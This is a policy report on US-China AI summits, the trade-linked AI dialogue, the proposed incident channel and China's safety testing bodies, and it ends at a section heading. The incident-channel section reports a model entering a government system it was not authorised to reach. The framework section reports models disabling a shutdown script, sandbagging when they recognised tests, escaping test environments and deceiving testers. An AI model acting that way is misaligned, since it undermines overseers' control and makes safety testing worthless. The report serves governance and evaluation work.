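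Chinese and American presidents have discussed AI at five meetings since 2023, with very uneven results. Some promises appear in both governments' accounts in nearly the same words, while the evidence for others comes from an American official's television interview.

### A promise to talk

Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. The Chinese account listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among areas for cooperation, along with a working group on narcotics, and did not connect it with risk.

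A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents were about to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's account contained such a pledge. The newspaper may have been wrong, or the officials may not have been ready. If Sullivan's timeline is right, work on the Lima statement had begun by the time of Woodside.

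### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that their countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese and American accounts contained both points in almost the same words. Wording this close usually means that officials settled the text beforehand, and neither side can easily claim later that the other misunderstood.

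China had not previously promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022, and the American one went further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, not early warning or the choice of targets.

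No PLA officer is known to have negotiated the statement, although the PLA operates China's nuclear forces. Xi could speak for those forces himself because he chairs the CMC. The Rocket Force probably had to change nothing to comply. China's leaders have always kept the decision to use nuclear weapons in their own hands. Since 1964 they have said that China would never use such weapons first, so they have had less need than some other nuclear powers to be able to launch within minutes. Disclosing the number or location of any weapons would have given the PLA a reason to object, but the statement disclosed neither. Officers may still have reviewed the draft in Beijing, since that would have left no public trace.

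The promise could constrain China more as its forces change. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. A leader with only a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on software, so the PLA would care a great deal about how much of the process counted as "the decision".

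### Beijing in May 2026

Trump and Xi's first agreement on AI was another promise to talk. On 19 May Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI in Beijing and that the two governments would hold a dialogue, Xinhua reported. He did not say which risks it would cover. Bessent told CNBC that the talks would develop best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. China would probably share that aim, but Guo did not announce it as a joint one.

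The two governments also described the rest of the summit differently. The White House presented the results as good news for businesses and consumers in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that China instead promoted a doctrine for the relationship, and that the two governments meant different things by "stability".

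The presidents left the practical arrangements for AI to others. After the summit, researchers at Fudan University noted that the two sides had not yet settled how to coordinate the dialogue or whom to send. Nobody signed anything on AI in May, as Stan (2026) pointed out in September in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. But her headline is too harsh, because officials held the promised dialogue in New York the day after she published the article.

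### Washington in September 2026

Shortly before the White House summit on 24 September, Trump said that "super intelligence", his name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

At the summit, Xi called for safeguards and for keeping AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public.

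The summit's results were modest. The two presidents agreed to set up the AI dialogue, with another meeting in November, and a channel for AI incidents. Two days earlier, Campbell (2026) had written in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the presidents might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

On these points the two governments' accounts match closely. Both describe a dialogue about the "risks and benefits" of AI. However, Berkowitz reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout. Although the name is unimportant, the difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

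According to Xinhua, the presidents endorsed the trade negotiators' results and gave instructions to implement them. The item on AI in the Chinese list contains no such instruction.

### Shenzhen in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss as well as AI. Their governments' accounts of what they said about AI barely overlap.

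In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view and not as an agreement, whereas it reported that the two sides "agreed" to prepare an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Xinhua did not mention military AI or record any reply from Trump on the subject.

The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. He said the presidents wanted a human to take part whenever SI makes "any military decisions" and did not want SI to be "autonomous for major military actions", Lawder and Chiacu reported. He then said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

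These versions would require quite different things. The first would apply to a single drone choosing a target over the Taiwan Strait. Under the last, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

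China's account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's, but he may still be right. Since 2021, Chinese diplomats have urged other countries to keep weapons under human control, so Xi would have given up little by agreeing. Xi may instead have repeated the general phrase he had used in Washington, and the Americans may have understood it to include weapons. Bessent had a reason to make the result sound firm. He called it one of the trip's major achievements, and Trump had few others to report, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026).

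The phrase "minimum guardrails" seems to come from Trump's NBC interview after the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". The article converts dollar amounts into yen, so it may be translated from Japanese, and Trump's exact words may have differed. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) supports the gist, reporting that Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

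BigGo Finance also wrote that the presidents had agreed to establish these guardrails, which goes further than the statements it quotes. It reported that Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents' approaches as contrasting.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi released a joint declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it. Reuters reported no clause extending the Lima promise on AI to Russia. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

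### Orders and rules after the summits

None of the five meetings produced a treaty on AI, and none of the promises includes a way for either side to check that the other is keeping it. The accounts of the meetings have no more legal weight than other readouts. Their authority inside China comes from Xi's position as head of the Party, the state and the CMC. The best evidence that a summit has bound anyone would be a CMC order, or a CAC or MIIT rule, that turned a phrase like "human control" into specific duties.

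| Meeting | Promise on AI | Who reported it | What followed publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Talks between governments | Both; only the United States linked them to advanced AI's risks | The Geneva talks, six months later |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; care in developing military AI | Both, in nearly the same words | No published Chinese order |
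| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Both; only the United States mentioned non-state actors | The New York talks, four months later |
| Washington, September 2026 | The AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both; only the United States reported agreement on the name "super intelligence" | No public confirmation of the November round |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions; undefined guardrails | The United States only; China reported Xi's general call for human control | Nothing by early December |

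The first two promises to talk led to meetings, but the promises about how to use AI have had no visible effect on Chinese orders or rules. The lack of a public order is only weak evidence that China has not acted on the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, because China would keep such an order secret and would not need a new one if its forces already complied. The US Congress put a policy on human control of nuclear weapons into its annual defence law in December 2024, but this largely repeated existing American policy.

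On the civilian side, MOFCOM published its draft export controls three weeks after the Washington summit. But it had been discussing limits with companies since July, so the summit cannot have started that work.

Trade had more follow-up than AI. In Washington the presidents endorsed a reciprocal tariff cut of $30 billion and told their officials to carry it out. On 13 November officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video, and China's commerce ministry said a working group on agriculture would meet soon, Ng reported. The tariff cuts are still not final, but trade officials had an explicit instruction and an amount to negotiate over, while the public accounts of the AI promises contain neither.

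### Whether only a summit can commit China

The case for summits is strongest on military AI, because only Xi can commit the PLA, and he is most likely to do so publicly when he meets the American president. His agreement would also help with civilian questions on which several ministries disagree, because no ministry could then refuse to cooperate.

China has also made commitments on AI without a meeting between Xi and an American president. It joined the declaration on frontier AI in Britain two weeks before the Woodside meeting, and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. The leadership presumably approved both, but officials negotiated them. A minister with approval from Beijing might well be able to agree to an exchange of testing methods.

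The presidents seem to do best when officials have prepared the text, even on military AI. The Lima statement took more than a year, and the two sides' wording matched. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) noted that the two countries' trade teams finished a round of talks in New York before the Washington summit. Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated there on creating the incident channel, which both governments announced within a week. No preparatory round on AI is known to have taken place before Shenzhen, where the accounts diverged.

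Five meetings are too few to prove that preparation caused the difference in results. Trump's dislike of regulation could also explain the vague result in Shenzhen, although it did not prevent an agreement on the incident channel in September.

Preparation also gives other officials a stake in the result, which matters when leaders change. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press in September that personal diplomacy was important. But he saw the new emphasis on working-level contacts and military dialogue as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that does not extend to their successors. The Lima statement dates from a previous administration, and Bessent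 did not refer to it in his reported remarks about military AI.

A promise from the leaders that nobody can check may not satisfy American politicians either. When the new dialogue became public in May, Senator Andy Kim, a former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to it but needed to know the details. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and feared that talks would lead to theft of intellectual property.

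Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, will probably take up much of their time, so AI may get little attention. But the presidents could clear up the uncertainty about Shenzhen without a long discussion if their officials drafted one sentence on AI in military operations and both governments published it, as they did after Lima. If China declined, the Americans would have reason to suspect that Bessent had overstated what Xi had agreed to.

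## The 2026 AI dialogue inside the trade talks

In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng took over the AI talks from the diplomats who had met in Geneva. The two were already negotiating with each other about tariffs, and they discussed AI during a round of trade talks. China's representative on AI was therefore much more senior than in 2024, but his main business with the Americans was trade.

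### The search for a Chinese counterpart

On 6 May 2026, a week before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Bessent was leading the American preparations, but Beijing had not yet named his counterpart, as Arámburo noted in *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Chinese ministries may have been competing for the role, or, just as likely, Beijing saw no reason to name anyone before the presidents agreed to hold talks.

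That second explanation no longer worked after the summit. Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. By late July the two governments had still not settled the date, place or agenda, according to Quartz, citing a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. One of these sources expected China to spend another month deciding which ministries' officials to send. That fits what usually happens when several bodies of equal rank share a subject, but the source did not mention a dispute over who should lead the delegation.

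The American choice of Bessent probably narrowed China's options. Chinese officials insist on matching counterparts, as the Pentagon found in 2021, and Bessent's counterpart was already He Lifeng, China's "lead person" for economic and trade affairs with the United States. In July the two men held a video call in which He Lifeng complained about new American trade curbs. If Washington had picked the secretary of state instead, Foreign Minister Wang Yi would have been the obvious match. He Lifeng's role may therefore reflect how Washington organised itself as much as any decision in Beijing about who should control AI policy.

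China does not seem to have announced the choice before the meeting. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) publicised He's trip on 19 September and described its purpose as economic and trade consultations.

### New York, 20 September

He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met on a Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI and that the two sides would meet again, but he gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the two sides also discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI. Xinhua's summary, which Caixin carried, covered AI in a single clause at the end of a sentence about trade.

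That clause left open whether Vice-Premier He had led the AI discussion himself or handed it to a specialist. On 24 September MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong told reporters in Beijing that the vice-premier and Bessent, "as the respective leads", had held the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' English report, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions the dialogue but leaves out the two leads.

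Four days later MOFCOM's department for American and Oceanian affairs published a longer explanation of the trade round. The AI dialogue is the seventh of its ten items, between financial services and the extension of the tariff truce. The department repeated that He and Bessent were the leads and said the next dialogue would take place by the end of November.

MOFCOM called the dialogue the "first", a word the Foreign Ministry had used for the Geneva meeting two years earlier. Both uses were accurate, since MOFCOM meant the first dialogue under the trade mechanism. The wording suggests that China saw this as a new channel rather than the second round of the Geneva talks.

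None of these accounts names another Chinese body that took part. MOFCOM staff were almost certainly in the delegation, because the ministry announced the trip and explained the results. Officials from the CAC, MIIT, MOST or the NDRC may also have attended. If they did, the month of consultations reported in July ended in a decision that China did not announce.

In the same document, MOFCOM was much more specific about farming. It said that its own officials and Greer's office would jointly lead a new agriculture working group, which would include regulators from both countries and meet before the end of 2026. The paragraph on AI names two leaders and nobody below them. Regulators' participation matters at least as much for AI as for farming, because He would need them to explain what Chinese developers already have to do and what a new promise would change.

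In July, China reportedly wanted technical engagement instead of political talks, so its choice of a vice-premier is also hard to explain. He is an economic official with no known expertise in AI safety. Unnamed specialists might have done the technical work in New York, or China might have wanted the two leads to open the dialogue and leave the details to others. A person close to the Chinese negotiators later said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November. This makes a serious technical discussion in New York unlikely, even if specialists attended.

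### Two answers from the Foreign Ministry

On 28 September, the day MOFCOM published its explanation, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", Xinhua reported.

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn.

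| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Is the dialogue a sufficient framework for global AI governance? | China is willing to use it, along with other channels, and wants the UN to be the main one |
| 8 October | When will the dialogue meet, and will senior officials attend? | Ask the competent department |

The two answers are consistent. Guo was stating China's general position, which is the Foreign Ministry's job, while Mao declined to discuss the arrangements for a meeting. Together with MOFCOM's statements, they suggest that the Foreign Ministry does not run this dialogue, although it ran the Geneva talks. MOFCOM is the most likely "competent department", because it had promised to stay in close contact with the Americans about follow-up work under the trade mechanism.

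However, Foreign Ministry spokespeople often refer reporters to another department, sometimes because they have no approved answer. Mao's reply does not prove that her colleagues were absent from New York or had no part in preparing China's position. Nor does it show that MOFCOM decides the substance, since a ministry can book the rooms and write the press releases for a dialogue whose content comes from the CAC or a Party commission. The Bloomberg question was also slightly inaccurate, because MOFCOM had already announced a first meeting, and Mao might have avoided it partly for that reason.

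### The agenda

The September summit turned the New York discussion into a standing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, a scope that covers almost any AI issue. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The most detailed Chinese view of the agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster that often comments on negotiations with the United States. Its 2 October post, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which Wallstreetcn republished, proposed three directions for the November dialogue. The author had spoken to someone close to the negotiating team, but Chinese officials have not adopted the proposals.

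First, the two countries would have to agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. Quartz reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had expected the first meeting to deal with definitions too, including what a frontier model is. No public account of the New York talks contains such a definition, and the post treated the question as still open.

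The second direction was incident reporting. The post called for rules on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. It argued that nobody could learn how the risks were changing without a record of cases built from these reports.

The third item was wider participation, meaning that China should have a full part in discussions of AI and more countries should be heard. This resembles the Foreign Ministry's programme at the United Nations, and a trade ministry would be poorly placed to negotiate it. It is also the item Washington is least likely to accept. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

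Bessent's list overlapped with the Chinese one only on incidents. The other items he listed in his speech of 10 November were the exchange on testing models before release and another on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to a report that ChinaTechNews.com republished. He presented the dialogue as a way to avoid misunderstandings and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary listed none of these areas.

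Testing methods may be the easiest place to start, because each side could learn something without giving anything up. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution event in October where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

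Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought the federal government might move slowly and California could try out cooperation first. The state already has a memorandum with the NDRC on low-carbon development, so the idea has a precedent. But a state government could do little about incidents that threaten national security.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete AI agreement between the two governments since Trump returned to office. The day after the New York meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they would open a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents. In November he called it a direct way for each government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. Officials have published very little else about it.

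| Question | What officials have said | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident | How much harm, and whether near misses or military systems count |
| Who sends and receives it? | The two governments | Which offices, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| How fast must it arrive? | Swiftly | A deadline |
| What must it contain? | Nothing | The model, its developer, its targets and any technical details |
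| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side may ask questions, offer help or demand a shutdown |
| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing | Any penalty |

An accident in June 2026 shows why it matters what triggers a notification. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A rule based on loss of control would require the United States to tell China about an event like this, because the model entered a system it was not supposed to enter. A rule based on danger to the other country would not, because the victim was Australian and the harm was small.

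Each rule has drawbacks. A low threshold would produce many messages, most of them about embarrassing mistakes at American companies, and American officials might worry about revealing their developers' weaknesses to a rival. China would have the same worry about its own companies. With a high threshold, the line might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, proposed avoiding the argument at first through "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including cases that are already public, and share more as they gain trust. This is sensible, but it would not help much during a fast-moving accident.

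Deciding who should handle calls in China is also harder than it looks. The CAC already receives reports of major cybersecurity incidents from Chinese network operators, and the police investigate hacking, but neither is a trade authority. The channel came out of the dialogue that He Lifeng leads. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American bank, the company might tell the CAC, which would then have to contact He's staff or MOFCOM before anyone warned the Treasury. Each step takes time and gives someone a reason to wait for approval. A direct line from the CAC, or from one of the technical bodies that could assess an incident, would be faster, but the Chinese government would have to authorise whichever body ran it to speak to foreigners beforehand.

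According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A message could reduce that danger, but only if the people who would order a response saw and believed it. If an escaped agent disrupted a military network, those people would be military officers in both countries. The governments are negotiating a separate memorandum for crisis communication between the two militaries, and no official has explained how the military line would connect to the AI line.

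The two governments have so far agreed only that an AI channel should exist. Some headlines compared it to the nuclear hotline, but that hotline has equipment at each end and operators who test it constantly.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months, and he was due to travel there with Trump. As of 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI talks, EconoTimes reported. Neither government is known to have published an account of a round, including its participants or results.

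Accounts of that week offer some indirect evidence that no formal AI round took place in Shenzhen. Ng described the trade results in detail, including the Board of Trade's first meeting, but mentioned no parallel meeting on AI. The two governments would have had good reason to publicise a formal round, since they had little else to show on AI. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column of 24 November also still described the round as due.

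A meeting could still have taken place. MOFCOM waited six days to announce the trade board's session, and a round held at the end of November could have taken even longer to become public. Bessent and Chinese officials might also have talked on the sidelines of the summit and counted that as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would itself advance the dialogue. On 20 November he described what the presidents had agreed about military uses of AI, but in his reported remarks he did not mention a separate session with He.

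If the governments did miss the date, the division of authority in Beijing is only one possible reason. Another is that the presidents met during a new dispute over American restrictions on AI chips. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, also told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might prefer to show results where they could. A risk of placing AI inside trade talks is that officials can neglect it for months and still report progress on other subjects. MOFCOM expected more senior trade contacts before the end of the year, which would give He and Bessent another chance.

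Chan had hoped for two modest results from November that he considered feasible: a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. The governments had promised both in September, but by early December there was no public sign that either was operating.

### What He Lifeng can promise

He's role does show that China's leaders approved of the talks. Chan stressed the importance of a "green light from the top in China", and a vice-premier on the Politburo would hardly open a dialogue with the United States without one. But permission to talk does not confer authority over the result, and that authority varies with the kind of promise.

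He could commit China most easily on AI exports. MOFCOM runs the trade talks alongside him and drafts the export catalogue with MOST, so he could agree to refuse particular exports or to warn the Americans about new restrictions. He could probably also agree that Chinese and American experts will compare testing methods. The Chinese experts would come from other ministries, but those ministries would not have to change any rules or give up any powers.

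A promise to test every frontier model before release would be harder for He to deliver, because the CAC would have to enforce much of it. Both the CAC and MOST answer to Party commissions whose chairs, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, outrank him. He could bring an American proposal home with a recommendation, and his position as head of the office of Xi's economic commission would help him get a hearing, but he could not order the CAC to accept it.

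He Lifeng has faced similar limits in trade. He and Bessent agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion, but MOFCOM said both countries still had to complete domestic legal procedures before the cuts took effect. An AI promise could follow the same route, with He negotiating the terms and the leadership then instructing the regulators. If so, the Americans should treat anything he accepts on frontier models as provisional until the CAC or the State Council publishes a rule.

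Unlike the Geneva talks, the trade mechanism could link chip controls to AI safety measures. China wanted relief from chip controls in 2024, but the American delegates at Geneva had no mandate to discuss it. He Lifeng regularly complains to Bessent about trade restrictions, so the two could negotiate over chips and safety together if their presidents allowed it. No official account of the AI dialogue mentions such a bargain. The link could also do harm, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt the incident channel when someone needed it.

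He Lifeng cannot commit China to anything on military uses of AI. He is not a member of the CMC and gives no orders to the PLA, and MOFCOM's description of his dialogue mentions neither weapons nor armed forces. American officials may still be tempted to raise the subject with him, because Bessent's phrase about human judgment could cover weapons and Bessent also announced the presidents' understanding on military AI in November. He Lifeng could pass the message to Xi, but only Xi or the CMC could answer it.

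## The technical bodies that would carry out and check an agreement

Soon after negotiators reached an agreement on AI, engineers in China would have to define which abilities count as dangerous, write and run the tests, and produce results that American specialists could believe. At least six Chinese organisations have some of the skills needed. They answer to different sponsors, and none appears to have the power to make a company hand over a model.

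| Organisation | Sponsor | Work that an agreement could use | Authority over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks; reportedly under the NDRC | Contacts with foreign safety institutes | None known |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | A safety benchmark for AI models | Advises MIIT, which can regulate |
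| National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) | The Standardization Administration, with guidance from the CAC | Standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework | Mostly voluntary standards, which regulators can enforce indirectly |
| National emergency response centre (CNCERT) | CAC | Collecting and analysing reports of cyber incidents | Leaves penalties to the CAC and the police |
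| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state, with strong support from the Shanghai government | Evaluations of Chinese and American models | None known |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | The Beijing city government supports it | A benchmark for frontier risks | None known |

### A network instead of an institute

CnAISDA began work in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name means "research network", which is more accurate than the "association" in its English name. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT.

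Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to one government department and has its own staff of testers. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. Like CnAISDA, neither has the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. But each has a single management that can sign an agreement with a developer, protect the secrets it sees and publish one result. A Chinese developer that wanted to share an unreleased model with CnAISDA would have to choose among its members, some of which, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, build their own models.

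The network had one practical advantage for Beijing, which was that no ministry had to give up its own testers to create it. But it left CnAISDA's official standing unclear. Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that the association claimed government backing but that no official had publicly endorsed it. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* considered CnAISDA unlikely to take on the role of the American or British institute in the short term because of the complexity of China's regulatory system. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that CnAISDA had brought together leading experts but still faced obstacles to gaining influence.

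### Who speaks to foreign institutes

CnAISDA has been most visible abroad and at events for foreigners. Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua University institute organised its official side event in Paris on 11 February 2025, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, explained the association's purpose at another event in the city. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

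Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported that members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and other countries attended a CnAISDA event at the Shanghai conference. It has also described CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, but the institute is one of the network's organisers, not a ministry. When governments met at the British summit in 2023, a vice-minister from MOST represented China.

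The safety institutes of several countries have formed an international network that tests models jointly. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that the network left China out at its start and that China's part in the joint tests was uncertain in early 2025. There appears to be no public record of Chinese participation since then, or of any direct work between CnAISDA and its American counterpart. The American body evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, but it needed no Chinese help because anyone could download the weights.

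Unofficial contacts have gone further. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia AI also works with Chinese developers such as Z.AI, with which it wrote a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Although it can pass ideas between engineers, it cannot make commitments on behalf of the state.

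### Tests, standards and incident reports

CAICT has the closest link to a ministry that regulates industry. It launched its safety benchmark in 2024, and early versions covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power". But according to the newsletter ChinAI, the update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). All fifteen models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

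In February 2026 CAICT released a second version that also covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These additions would make it much better suited to an agreement on frontier models, but CAICT's priorities may limit its work on them. In a separate report, CAICT gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

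TC260 would be the natural body to write shared definitions. Authority over the committee is mixed, since it formally belongs to the national standards agency, takes guidance from the CAC and has had its secretariat in an institute under MIIT. Chatbot developers already use a TC260 standard to prepare the safety tests they file with the CAC, so a nominally voluntary standard can become a condition for launching a product. The committee has recently set up a working group on AI safety. It also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which Concordia AI found identifies 11 threats and mostly concerns immediate problems such as data leaks, though it includes limits on agents' autonomy.

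CNCERT handles cyber incidents and has long exchanged warnings with emergency teams abroad, experience that would be useful for the planned AI incident channel. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) reports that CNCERT also led work on the 2025 version of the safety framework. The announcement of the 2026 version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), does not name CNCERT among the drafters, but does name the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The list was incomplete, so CNCERT may still have taken part.

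The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published its own benchmark in February 2026, in Tong, Zhao and colleagues' *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026). Twenty of the paper's 21 authors list the institute as an affiliation, and 19 of those also list another organisation, usually a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This overlap makes it easy to share expertise, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many testers China has, because the same people may be listed under several organisations.

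### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, ten days before the White House summit. The framework sets the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times and calls for research towards common guidelines on catastrophic risks. In the preface, the committee asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

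The section on models describes specific forms of loss of control, in which models obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. In one reported example, given in a box, a model disabled a shutdown script to keep working. In others, models performed worse on purpose after recognising a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. These examples matter for an agreement because a model that recognises a test can make the result worthless.

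TC260's detailed discussion of misuse focuses on hacking. It says attackers can now use ordinary language to direct AI to carry out complex attacks, while defences that rely on fixed rules fall behind. It also notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A promise to fix a dangerous model after release would therefore offer little protection once people had downloaded it.

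Although the framework is only guidance, regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, quoted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported. One of the drafters described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks. An agreement could build on that system, but American officials would want to know who chooses the third parties.

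### How Shanghai AI Laboratory tests frontier models

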